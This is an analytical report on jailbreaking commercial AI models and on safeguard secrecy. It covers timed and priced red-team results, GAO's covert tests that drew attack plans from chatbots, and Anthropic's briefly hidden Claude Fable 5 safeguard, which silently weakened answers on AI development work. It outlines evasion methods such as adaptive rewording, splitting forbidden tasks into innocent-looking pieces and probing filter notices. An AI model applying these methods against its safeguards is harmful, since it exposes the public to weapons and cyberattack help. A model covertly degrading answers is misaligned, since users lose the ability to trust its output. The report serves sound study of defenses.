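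Someone who gets a convincing fake answer may act on it, whereas after a refusal they would know to look elsewhere. Anthropic's silently weakened answers on Fable 5 also raised this problem. Even if people were told that some answers are fake, they wouldn't know which ones to distrust. If the filter wrongly flagged a tenth of a virologist's requests, the virologist would have to check every answer, because any of them could be deliberately useless.

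## Timed and priced attacks on deployed models

Developers, governments and nonprofits have had people try to break commercial models and recorded the hours or dollars spent. The organizers mostly wanted to find flaws, so their results show fairly well how long attacks take but show the effect of secrecy only indirectly.

### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic reports that its first Constitutional Classifiers lowered the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Testers spent roughly 3,700 hours to find a single universal jailbreak. That figure is a better measure of how long a determined person would need to find a reliable jailbreak, which the success rate doesn't show.

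Some attacks that got past these classifiers also made the model less capable. Its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to as low as 32%, so a successful attacker might have gotten much worse help with chemistry. Anthropic didn't find this very reassuring, because the loss varied a lot between attacks and someone might find an attack that avoided it, as Boundary Point Jailbreaking later did.

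Testers made 198,000 attempts against the replacement, Constitutional Classifiers++, over 1,700 hours. They found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty before Claude Fable 5's launch also found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours.

The hours alone don't establish steady improvement. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, finding none in *T* hours rules out, with 95% confidence, an average search time shorter than about *T*/3 hours. This lower bound is roughly 570 hours for Constitutional Classifiers++ and 330 for Fable 5. One success in 3,700 hours rules out an average below about 780. The newer systems may well be stronger, but people haven't attacked them for long enough to show it this way.

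The hours are also totals across many people. A total of 3,700 hours is almost two years of full-time work for one person, but ten hours each for 370 people. An online community that shares its partial successes is more like the large group, so a 3,700-hour total doesn't imply two years of safety.

Anthropic's announcement of the newer system doesn't say how much the testers knew about its design. If they knew a lot, their failure suggests that the defense can hold up even when its design is disclosed. If they knew little, secrecy may be part of the reason they failed.

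### Expert time at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert took ten minutes to jailbreak the earlier system and more than seven hours to jailbreak the later one, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the second.

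The two times measure somewhat different tasks. The expert found and applied a publicly known vulnerability in the ten-minute test, but had to develop a new jailbreak in the seven-hour test. A developer could therefore have achieved part of the fortyfold increase just by fixing publicly known vulnerabilities.

An expert's seven hours also can't be compared directly with 3,700 hours in a bounty. AISI's staff attack models for a living, while many bounty entrants are trying it for the first time. The targets and the standards for success also differed.

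AISI's testers have sometimes had help that ordinary attackers lack. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave the institute unpublished prototypes of the safeguards, models with the guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models for tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its classifier system. AISI doesn't name the two systems in its timed comparison, so it is unclear whether its experts had such help there. If they did, seven hours is closer to the time a grey-box attack takes, where the attacker has partial knowledge of the system, and outsiders would have needed longer if the design was kept secret.

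The time needed to break a model depends at least as much on the subject of the request as on the date. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies about AISI's work, gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break than hosted ones. AISI attributes most of the variation between systems to how much effort the developer put into building and testing defenses. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and scores on a standard test of capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

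### Pricing attacks on four models

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, has tried to measure every developer on the same scale. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500 by hand. They sent these to each model through the interface that paying customers use, with no inside knowledge of its safeguards.

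To save money, Timm and colleagues tested each combination in stages, separately for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber misuse. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight harmful requests in a field, then on at least half of another 24. They tested those that passed both stages on the full set of 72 requests for that field. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set, so a "universal" jailbreak may cover only one field.

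The table shows results from July 2026. The cost is what the team spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Cost per universal jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | None found | 0 |
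| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | None found | 0 |

An expert's combination had a 46% chance of being a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 1.8% for a random combination. The expert didn't design combinations for any particular model, so this advantage came from general knowledge of how jailbreaks work, which a developer can't take away by hiding its own design.

Someone who needs only one jailbreak would stop at the first success. Timm and colleagues estimate this cost as roughly

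price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate,

with a correction for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other. An attacker who screens candidates cheaply would spend $102 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5's chemical safeguards. One who tests every candidate in full would spend $719. The price therefore depends on the attacker's method as well as on the defense. The estimates also count only the queries, so they leave out any accounts that a company would close along the way.

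Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the biological safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimate that finding one with this method would cost an attacker at least $14,200 in each case, if the method can find one at all. The figure is the same for all four because it reflects the limits of the test, and the true costs could differ greatly.

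An automated judge decided which answers counted as jailbreaks. Measured against human labels, it missed 24% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2% of the failures, so the table probably understates the number of jailbreaks. The judge checked for specific and relevant detail but not whether the instructions would work.

### GPT-5.6 Sol against adaptive attackers

The leaderboard used only attacks that were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that learn from a model's responses, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking. These methods are more expensive and tend to work better against the strongest defenses. The two zeros are therefore good evidence about copied attacks but weak evidence about attackers who adapt.

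GPT-5.6 had already done much worse against testers who could adapt their attacks. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security company Penligent, describes OpenAI's disclosures in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. The UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools to look for software flaws and develop exploits, and they seemed to leave the model's skills intact. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and added mitigations for them.

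At $200 an hour, $14,200 would pay for 71 hours of an expert's work. A jailbreak that takes a few hours to develop costs far less, so the leaderboard's minimum shouldn't be read as the lowest cost of breaking the model. OpenAI's fixes may have raised that cost by the time Timm and colleagues ran their tests in mid-July, but nobody has published a comparable measurement from after launch.

The value of the delay also depends on what the attacker gains. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol could discover vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. A few hours' work would therefore have given a skilled attacker useful help, but not a model that could complete such attacks on its own.

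### Why the leaderboard says little about secrecy

Along with the scores, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under the standard, developers' models should resist known or easily discovered combinations of the 67 building blocks, so that none reliably produces usable instructions for mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say developers can meet the standard with defenses that are already public and used by several companies. They recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activations, filtering requests and answers, and training the model not to let users override its developer's instructions.

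If that is right, missing secrets don't explain why Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly. Weaker developers seem mostly not to have done the work of building the defenses. A competitor could object, with some justification, that a published design leaves out the training data, the detailed rules and the lessons from many failed versions, since the strongest safeguards followed more than a year of work on layered defenses.

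Grok's history supports this reading. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse of Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. Grok's developer greatly improved its biological safeguards while neglecting the rest, and it's hard to see how a difference in secrecy could account for that.

Anthropic's test doesn't show whether disclosing a defense helps attackers. The company has described its classifiers in detail, and they withstood all 1,500 combinations, but the attackers didn't tailor their attacks to that description.

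Differences in strictness also complicate the comparison. When Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5, Anthropic was still blocking almost all biology queries, including harmless ones. The leaderboard uses only harmful requests, so it doesn't penalize filters for blocking harmless ones. Developers differ in how quickly they close accounts, too. A fair test of disclosure would have to hold effort, strictness and enforcement constant while changing only what attackers know. Comparing these four companies can't do that because they differ in all three.

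### Covert tests by the US government

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested whether ordinary-looking customers could get help with an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated October 2026 and released in November, covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as they were in the spring. Two of the four produced information for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced information for attacks on the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours. GAO doesn't say which product produced which information.

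The GAO investigators knew no more about the safeguards than any customer could. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a consultant's account of the full report, writes that they posed as people with limited knowledge of AI and used individual subscriber accounts. The prewritten prompts they tried first, based on public research, failed on all four platforms. They then chose each message in response to the last answer and got past the safeguards with common techniques. GAO had planned to give up after 24 working hours, but the investigators succeeded on every platform in less than half that time.

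Safeguards that withstood the scripted prompts failed when the investigators improvised, much as safeguards that withstood the leaderboard's fixed attacks failed against AISI's experts. In both cases, the successful attackers could react to the model's responses. The investigators could do this without knowing how the safeguards worked, using only the model's latest reply.

GAO's standard for success was lower than the others in that it required one workable plan rather than a jailbreak for a whole field, but stricter in that investigators checked the plans. They consulted a bomb squad commander and an official from an association of electric companies, and visited locations that the models had suggested. They judged that a person could probably carry out the plans, though they couldn't safely verify every step. GAO thought the models contributed by assembling existing information in hours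 instead of weeks or months.

Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. But the only suspension Brinsa describes came after the testing had ended. Two other companies deleted parts of the chat history the following day, when the investigators already had what they wanted. GAO couldn't tell whether safeguards or errors caused the deletions.

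OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test and concluded that three (less than 1%) fell short of its current policies. Both findings can be true, because a plan can consist of many answers that each look acceptable. This is a good reason to judge conversations as a whole. The companies also point out that they have changed their products since the spring.

### When a delay becomes protection

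A slow attack fails only if the attacker gives up, or if the developer catches the attacker or changes the defense in time. A simple model shows how much this depends on the developer. Let *A* be the average time an attacker needs and *D* the average time the developer needs to detect and stop the attack. If success and detection are each equally likely in every hour, the chance that detection comes first is

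*A* / (*A* + *D*).

The table applies this to AISI's two times, and to a case in which secrecy doubles the longer one.

| Average time to detection | 10-minute attack | 7-hour attack | 14-hour attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14% | 88% | 93% |
| 1 day | 0.7% | 23% | 37% |
| 30 days | 0.02% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

A developer that takes a month to notice an attack gains almost nothing by making it 40 times slower. Keeping the defense's design secret, if that doubled the attack time again, would stop about one more attacker in a hundred. If the developer detected attacks in a day, the same secrecy would stop 14 more in a hundred. Cutting detection time from a day to an hour would help that developer much more than secrecy, raising the share of seven-hour attacks it stops from 23% to 88%.

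Attackers keep what they have learned after a developer closes their accounts, so the developer also has to change the defense enough to make that knowledge useless. At one query per second, the automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers would take about eight days. If the company replaced the classifier every 30 days, the attacker would have 22 days to use the jailbreak. Secrecy that doubled the search time would cut this to 14 days. Replacing the classifier weekly would defeat the attacker in either case, provided that nothing the attacker had learned carried over to the new one, but Anthropic took several weeks to revise its biology rules.

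Developers can block a particular jailbreak much faster than they can replace a classifier, but doing so may achieve much less. They block jailbreaks that circulate widely, so Timm and colleagues rebuilt the ideas behind public ones in new wording, and many of these versions worked on Grok and Gemini. AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 suggests a similar problem, since fixing the attacks from one round didn't prevent new ones in the next.

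Attackers can also give up on a well-defended model and try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, describes a race in which an attacker loses interest, gets noticed, or finds a model they can break, whichever happens first. Someone who needs help that any of the four models could provide can pay Grok's price of $58, even if Anthropic makes Fable 5 harder to break. Anthropic's secrecy therefore protects the public mainly where Fable 5 can do something that the weaker models can't.

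That lead is temporary. AISI notes that the cost of building a model with any given capability has fallen quickly, which makes it increasingly hard to ensure that every such model has good safeguards. It still sees value in an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it cheaply. Governments could use that time to strengthen oversight, and companies could use the same capability to repair software or prepare medical defenses. If another developer releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards after two months, the buffer ends, even if the first company could have kept its filter's design secret for a year.

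## Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard and its reversal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever one of these classifiers passed a request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The announcement didn't mention another new safeguard, which limited Fable 5's help with "frontier LLM development", the building of the most advanced language models.

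Anthropic described that safeguard on page 13 of the system card, a 319-page safety document. The company has since replaced the passage, but the programmer Simon Willison had already copied it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). Fable 5 would still answer flagged requests, but less well and without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

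Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that criticism began within hours of the release. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that Anthropic gave in late Wednesday evening. It apologized and said that flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did.

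### How the safeguard weakened answers

Anthropic named three methods it might use. Prompt modification changes the text the model reads. Steering vectors add a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations to push its behavior in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts a small number of weights. Anthropic's original text had ruled out a quiet switch to a lesser model, but some coverage, including Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, described one.

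The difference matters to users because outsiders have measured Opus 4.8's abilities, while nobody outside Anthropic knew how a deliberately weakened Fable 5 would perform. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 discloses that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. It discusses these failures under model welfare because they seemed to distress the model. It also reports that the launched version caused no increase in apparent distress, which is only indirect evidence about the quality of the answers.

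The safeguard targeted work such as building pretraining pipelines, setting up infrastructure for training across many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic worried about speeding up rivals who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker protections. It later gave Fortune a national security reason too, saying it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimize their own chips and erode the American lead (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

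### Why visible safeguards have to be broader

Anthropic's developer account explained the original choice in a statement, which frb1 copied in full in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," the company wrote, adding that this takes time. An invisible safeguard could target requests more narrowly, so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company now called this choice "the wrong tradeoff".

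The reasoning is that attackers who see a refusal notice know their wording failed, so they reword the request until the notice stops appearing. A narrow filter that catches only obvious wordings soon fails, so the developer has to widen it to catch the rewordings, and the wider filter also catches more harmless requests. If the safeguard silently weakens the answer instead, attackers always get a reply and have to judge its quality to find out whether the wording worked.

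Suppose a narrow filter catches nine out of ten rewordings of a forbidden request. If it notifies users when it catches one, attackers need ten tries on average and know immediately when they have succeeded. If it weakens the answers without telling users, attackers have to test them. When normal answers to a coding task work 80% of the time and weakened ones 60%, attackers need about 30 answers to tell which kind they are getting at odds of 20 to 1. Checking ten wordings would therefore take about 300 requests. A filter that notifies users would have to catch 299 out of every 300 rewordings to require that many.

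Anthropic's argument is therefore sound, but 300 requests is a small obstacle. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes), so 300 answers of 10,000 tokens would cost about $150. The intended targets were AI developers, who can easily afford this and routinely evaluate models. Hiding the safeguard might delay them much longer on work that is slow to check, such as a chip design or code that must run on thousands of machines. Anthropic has published no evidence that the safeguard slowed anyone down, and the hidden version ran for a few days at most.

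Anthropic also made its cybersecurity and biology safeguards visible from the start, although it considered those subjects dangerous enough to need strong protection. It had worked on classifiers for those subjects for longer. For AI development, it seems to have relied on secrecy because it hadn't had time to make the safeguard robust.

### What honest researchers could not know

An honest researcher would also need about 30 answers to detect the weakening, and would usually have no reason to run the test. With the same assumed success rates, only about one in 1,700 of an average user's failed answers would be weakened, because the safeguard affected so little traffic.

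Anthropic expected the effects to be concentrated in a small share of organizations, so the average understates the effect on them. If 0.1% of organizations accounted for all the affected requests and sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would weaken the answers to about 30% of their requests, and these would make up 46% of their failed answers. If they sent ten times the average traffic, it would weaken about 3% of their answers. A machine learning researcher couldn't tell whether her organization was affected, so she couldn't tell whether an experiment had failed because of a bad idea, an ordinary mistake by the model or the safeguard.

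Critics also worried about the effect on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. In Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5 visibly fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its trials, which gives readers a likely reason for the gap. If Fable 5's answers had been silently weakened instead, an outside tester would have concluded that the model was less capable than it was.

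The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that users would suspect far more answers than the safeguard affected. If they worried about 3% of their queries, they would doubt 100 answers for every one that Anthropic had weakened. He thought a visible downgrade would be less disruptive, even if it affected ten times as many requests, or 0.3%. These percentages are illustrations, and nobody measured how many users were worried. But several people replying to Anthropic's statement said that silent changes had made it impossible to compare results.

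A hidden safeguard also gives the developer less information about mistaken flags. Anthropic asked people to report them through its apps or an appeal form, and said the reports would help it tune the classifiers. Users can't report a flag they don't know about. The company could still review samples of flagged traffic, but its claim of "very few false positives" was much harder for anyone else to check.

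### The arguments on each side

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, made the fullest case against the policy in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user "categorically misaligned", and he could no longer trust Fable 5 in his own field of building models. He also thought the policy was inconsistent because Anthropic told people when it blocked help with cyberattacks but not when it blocked help with competing models. This made the hidden safeguard look like a way to protect its market position. He asked why the company hadn't used a classifier that openly downgraded AI research requests. Anthropic adopted that solution within two days, so a visible safeguard was evidently feasible, though it produced more false positives.

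Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". He said it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behavior. This may hurt other developers too, since people who suspect one company's motives may also doubt a rival's honest warning about biological weapons.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic could keep using its best model for frontier research while holding others back, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. He proposed instead that the leading company agree not to use its top model for frontier research, while everyone else could. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes a similar complaint from Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect, who said Anthropic seemed to be telling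 the public that it trusted nobody else to do AI research.

Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, suggested that the model would become "a bit dumb" when people used it for AI research on Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had said the safeguard targeted a much narrower range of work. Neyshabur may well have been wrong about the scope, but a medical researcher couldn't have checked, because the model didn't show when the safeguard was acting.

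Mowshowitz presented the best case for the original choice, although he considered it a serious mistake. He thought it was the most user-friendly option that met Anthropic's requirements, if judged only by the answers people received. Anthropic has a legitimate interest in keeping rivals from using its product to build competing ones, and its terms of service already prohibited this. But a foreign competitor can ignore the terms and replace a banned account, so technical measures are the main way to enforce them.

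He also pointed out that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see, since training shapes what a model will and won't do. This is a fair reply to demands for complete visibility. However, training gives everyone the same model, and outsiders can measure its weaknesses. Fable 5's safeguard altered the model only for particular requests, so tests using other requests would have missed the change.

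We can't tell from the reaction how much people object to invisibility alone, because the critics were complaining about several things at once. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Lambert said the change addressed a key concern but did not restore trust. The notices did not address Howard's objection. The most prominent critics also worked on AI, so they were among those most likely to feel targeted. If Anthropic had hidden a narrow safeguard against nerve agents, fewer people might have protested, though chemists would have found it just as hard to know which answers to trust.

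### Existence, triggers and action

Anthropic disclosed that the safeguard existed and roughly what triggered it, but concealed when the safeguard acted. The reversal mainly changed that last part.

| | June 9 | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| That the safeguard exists | In the system card but not the launch announcement | In the system card and a public statement |
| What triggers it | A general description with three examples | The same examples, plus a category for each blocked API request |
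| That it has just acted | Hidden | Shown every time |

Disclosing only that a safeguard exists can be a poor compromise. Rivals who read page 13 knew to test the answers. Honest researchers who read it knew that some answers might be weakened but not which ones, the same problem that deceptive answers create in experiments. Concealing the safeguard's existence would have avoided the immediate suspicion but risked a worse scandal if a user or employee had revealed it. Anthropic deserves some credit for describing the policy at all, although putting it deep in the system card and leaving it out of the announcement made the company look evasive.

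A notice also reveals something about what triggers the safeguard. In Anthropic's apps, the user sees which model answered. In the API, the interface that programmers use, the system by default blocks the request and returns a reason with a structured category. That category helps an honest programmer decide whether to retry, switch models or appeal, but an automated attacker can also use it to learn which classifier to work on next. A notice that named only the model that answered would have met most of the critics' demands while revealing less.

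A detailed list of triggers, like the one Anthropic published for cybersecurity that summer, would help researchers plan their work, but it wouldn't tell them whether a particular answer was weakened, because classifiers make mistakes. Notices are therefore more valuable to honest users than a better description of the rule, at least when a weakened answer would otherwise look normal.

### What visibility cost

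Anthropic warned that the visible version would produce more false positives while it improved the classifiers, but didn't say how many more. In the revised system card, the company replaced the estimate of 0.03% of traffic with an assurance that the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". Without a new figure, there is no way to tell whether the flagged share rose.

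There was also little time to compare the two versions, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12 under a US export control directive. Users were already complaining about unnecessary fallbacks, but the biology and cybersecurity classifiers caused many of them. On June 10, for example, the journalist Timothy Lee asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system downgraded him to Opus 4.8. That kind of mistake isn't evidence about the drawbacks of making the AI development safeguard visible.

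If the share had risen tenfold, as in Mowshowitz's example, a service with ten million requests a month would have flagged 30,000 of them instead of 3,000. The additional 27,000 would have been answered by a good but less capable model, with a notice explaining why. That is a small inconvenience for most users, but it could be a serious loss for a team that needs Fable 5's extra ability and does nothing Anthropic wants to prevent. The narrower hidden safeguard might not have flagged that team's requests, so the wider flagging that came with notices could harm some honest users even though the notices help others.

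Some of this burden should ease over time, since Anthropic's summer revision made the biology safeguard much narrower without hiding it. But that safeguard started out unusually broad, so the AI development classifier may have had less room to improve.

### Later Claude models and OpenAI's rerouting

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, describes safeguards in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The company chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable, but it reports fewer unintended blocks than Fable 5 had at launch. The table of contents lists a section on the effects of fallback but none on safeguards for AI development, so it is unclear whether Anthropic kept that restriction.

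OpenAI had rerouted users without adequate notice earlier in 2026. When its systems detected possible use of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex for cyberattacks, they sent the requests to another model. In a message quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company said it planned to notify users of rerouting "in all of our Codex surfaces". It also offered a page where they could verify their identity and regain access. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that by the end of April, users saw a notice when the system rerouted them to GPT-5.2.

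OpenAI presented the missing notices as something it still had to add, while Anthropic had decided against them. OpenAI's rerouted users also got an intact, if weaker, model. But a programmer who didn't know about the switch could still have blamed GPT-5.3-Codex for another model's mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged in *Trusted Access for Cyber* that its monitors might affect legitimate security work while it calibrated them, so some rerouted users were probably defenders.

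## What developers publish and withhold about their safeguards

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok, formerly called xAI) all publish documents about how they prevent misuse. They release system cards or model cards with new models, and each has a safety framework that sets out its general policy on severe risks such as biological weapons. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the nonprofit evaluator METR counted twelve companies with a safety framework. All twelve promised safeguards for deployed models, and nine defined capability thresholds.

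Capability thresholds are levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, at which a developer must add protections. They are separate from the scores at which a classifier blocks a request, so a developer can publish its capability thresholds in full without revealing anything about those scores.

### Five developers compared

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, compared the frameworks current in 2025. The table combines its findings with the companies' own documents. The entries for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI describe their 2025 policies, which may have changed since.

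| Developer | Safeguards it names | Detail it gives | Safeguard model with public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Classifiers, access controls, refusal training, monitoring | Two-stage design, training method, examples of what it blocks and allows | None |
| OpenAI | Refusal training, real-time classifiers, account enforcement | Lists the layers for a given model, but its framework has only illustrative examples | gpt-oss-safeguard |
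| Google | Mitigations that it reviews before launch and can update later | Describes the review process more than the safeguards | ShieldGemma |
| Meta | Fine-tuning, misuse filtering, staged release | Gives examples and leaves the choice to each release | Llama Guard |
| SpaceXAI | Safety training, filters, system prompts | Names the filters' subjects, such as biological weapons | None |

All five developers disclose that they have safeguards, but only Anthropic explains in much detail how its main filter works. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights and blocking thresholds of their main classifiers private. Both now tell users when they reroute a request to a weaker model, although Anthropic at first hid one safeguard on Fable 5 and OpenAI was slow to add notices to its coding tools.

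A short disclosure can give attackers and customers little information, as SpaceXAI's model cards show. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported that a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation) provided extra protection, and that the company was exploring further safeguards for later models. A month later, the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) added that the company also applied input filters to API customers' requests. An attacker might conclude that disguising the request matters more than disguising the answer, but could have discovered the filters from a few blocked requests. A customer learns that the filters exist, but not which legitimate work they might interrupt.

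### A published list of what the filter should block

In July 2026 Anthropic published much more about Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, including a list that sorts requests into four categories by whether they are more useful to attackers or defenders.

| Category | Why it is there | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Helps attackers far more than defenders | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
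| High-risk dual use | Routine for security professionals, but imitates real attacks | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Mostly defensive | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Almost no potential for abuse | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs | Allow, so any block is probably a mistake |

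The list has 35 entries, 18 in the two categories Anthropic means to block. An attacker without the list could send ten test requests on each entry, which would take about six minutes at one request per second and trigger around 200 flags. If Anthropic banned accounts after 50 flags and new ones cost $20, the attacker would spend about $80 to learn roughly what the list contains, so publishing it saves attackers very little time or money.

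A published list of prohibited subjects saves honest users more effort than it saves attackers, because honest users can't safely probe for the limits themselves. A security analyst who tested 18 prohibited subjects could lose her account and look like an attacker. With the list, she can see in advance that some work defenders do regularly, such as testing whether malware can evade detection, is prohibited.

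An attacker could use the list to plan an attack that stays within the permitted categories. Anthropic describes a test of the later Fable 5.1 in which the contractor Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. In ten cases, the testers split a forbidden task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and never showed the model the target or the overall aim. Six of these attempts produced no working exploit, and the other four succeeded only after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do comparable work without Fable 5.1's help.

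This is modest evidence that knowing the boundary helps. Anthropic doesn't say whether the testers worked from its list, and any competent attacker would guess that a request to fix a flaw gets further than a request to exploit it. The method also took a lot of manual work and was specific to each task, so it would be hard to share.

One entry was unclear even to honest readers. Anthropic wanted to block "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. But a programmer looking for bugs doesn't know in advance how hard they are to find, and the boundary moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic adopted a clearer rule that users can apply before they send a request. The model may look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the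 form in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't.

### The safety margin

Anthropic says it deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. This explains why some requests in the low-risk category are blocked and others are allowed. The explanation helps users understand that a block isn't an accusation. Attackers mainly learn from it that a first success may have gotten them only into the margin. Anthropic illustrates the margin with a diagram but gives no figure for its width.

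Publishing the share of requests that Fable 5's classifiers block would help a company decide whether to build a scanning tool on the model, because a 10% failure rate would be a nuisance but a 60% rate would make the tool useless. Keeping the figure private barely slows attackers down, since anyone could estimate it to within about ten percentage points with 100 test requests.

Anthropic disclosed less about biology. When it announced its rewritten rules in August 2026, it said it had carefully written detailed exceptions for benign uses, but it didn't publish the rules. It named a few kinds of request that should now succeed, such as interpreting lab results, and three fields that would still trigger a fallback. A nurse can probably tell from this whether her requests will succeed, but a biochemist whose work borders on toxicology can't. Anthropic acknowledged that the model wasn't yet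 usable for professional biology research.

There is a reasonable case for treating cybersecurity and biology differently. Cybersecurity professionals already share long public lists of attack techniques, so attackers learned little about the field from Anthropic's categories. A novice, however, might learn which steps matter in biology from a detailed list of worrying ones. The list's content would pose that risk even if the classifier were perfect.

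### Error rates and known failures

Error rates are among the safest things to publish. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a 0.05% false positive rate, which is almost useless to an attacker but helps customers compare products.

For the biology revision, Anthropic reported only the 85% drop in fallbacks. That could mean the classifier now triggers on 0.15% of a user's requests instead of 1%, or on 6% instead of 40%. The reduction is encouraging, but users can't tell from it how often their requests will trigger a fallback.

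Even a precise refusal rate can mislead readers who miss what it covers. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests sent through the API, and 0.34% of them when given the system prompt from the company's chat service. Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers and other added safeguards, so the figures cover only the model's own refusals. The 0.34% figure would greatly understate a security analyst's chance of being blocked.

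The same tests offer some evidence that a published safeguard can work. Anthropic publishes its chat system prompts. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 5.3% of harmful requests without its system prompt and 0.5% with it. The tests used single, fixed requests, so they don't show how well the prompt would work against someone who had read it and adapted.

Anthropic is also fairly open about some failures. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, says that the company took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks its testers found privately. It doesn't say how long the fixes took. Attackers would especially want to know that, but outsiders would also need it to judge whether secrecy was gaining useful time.

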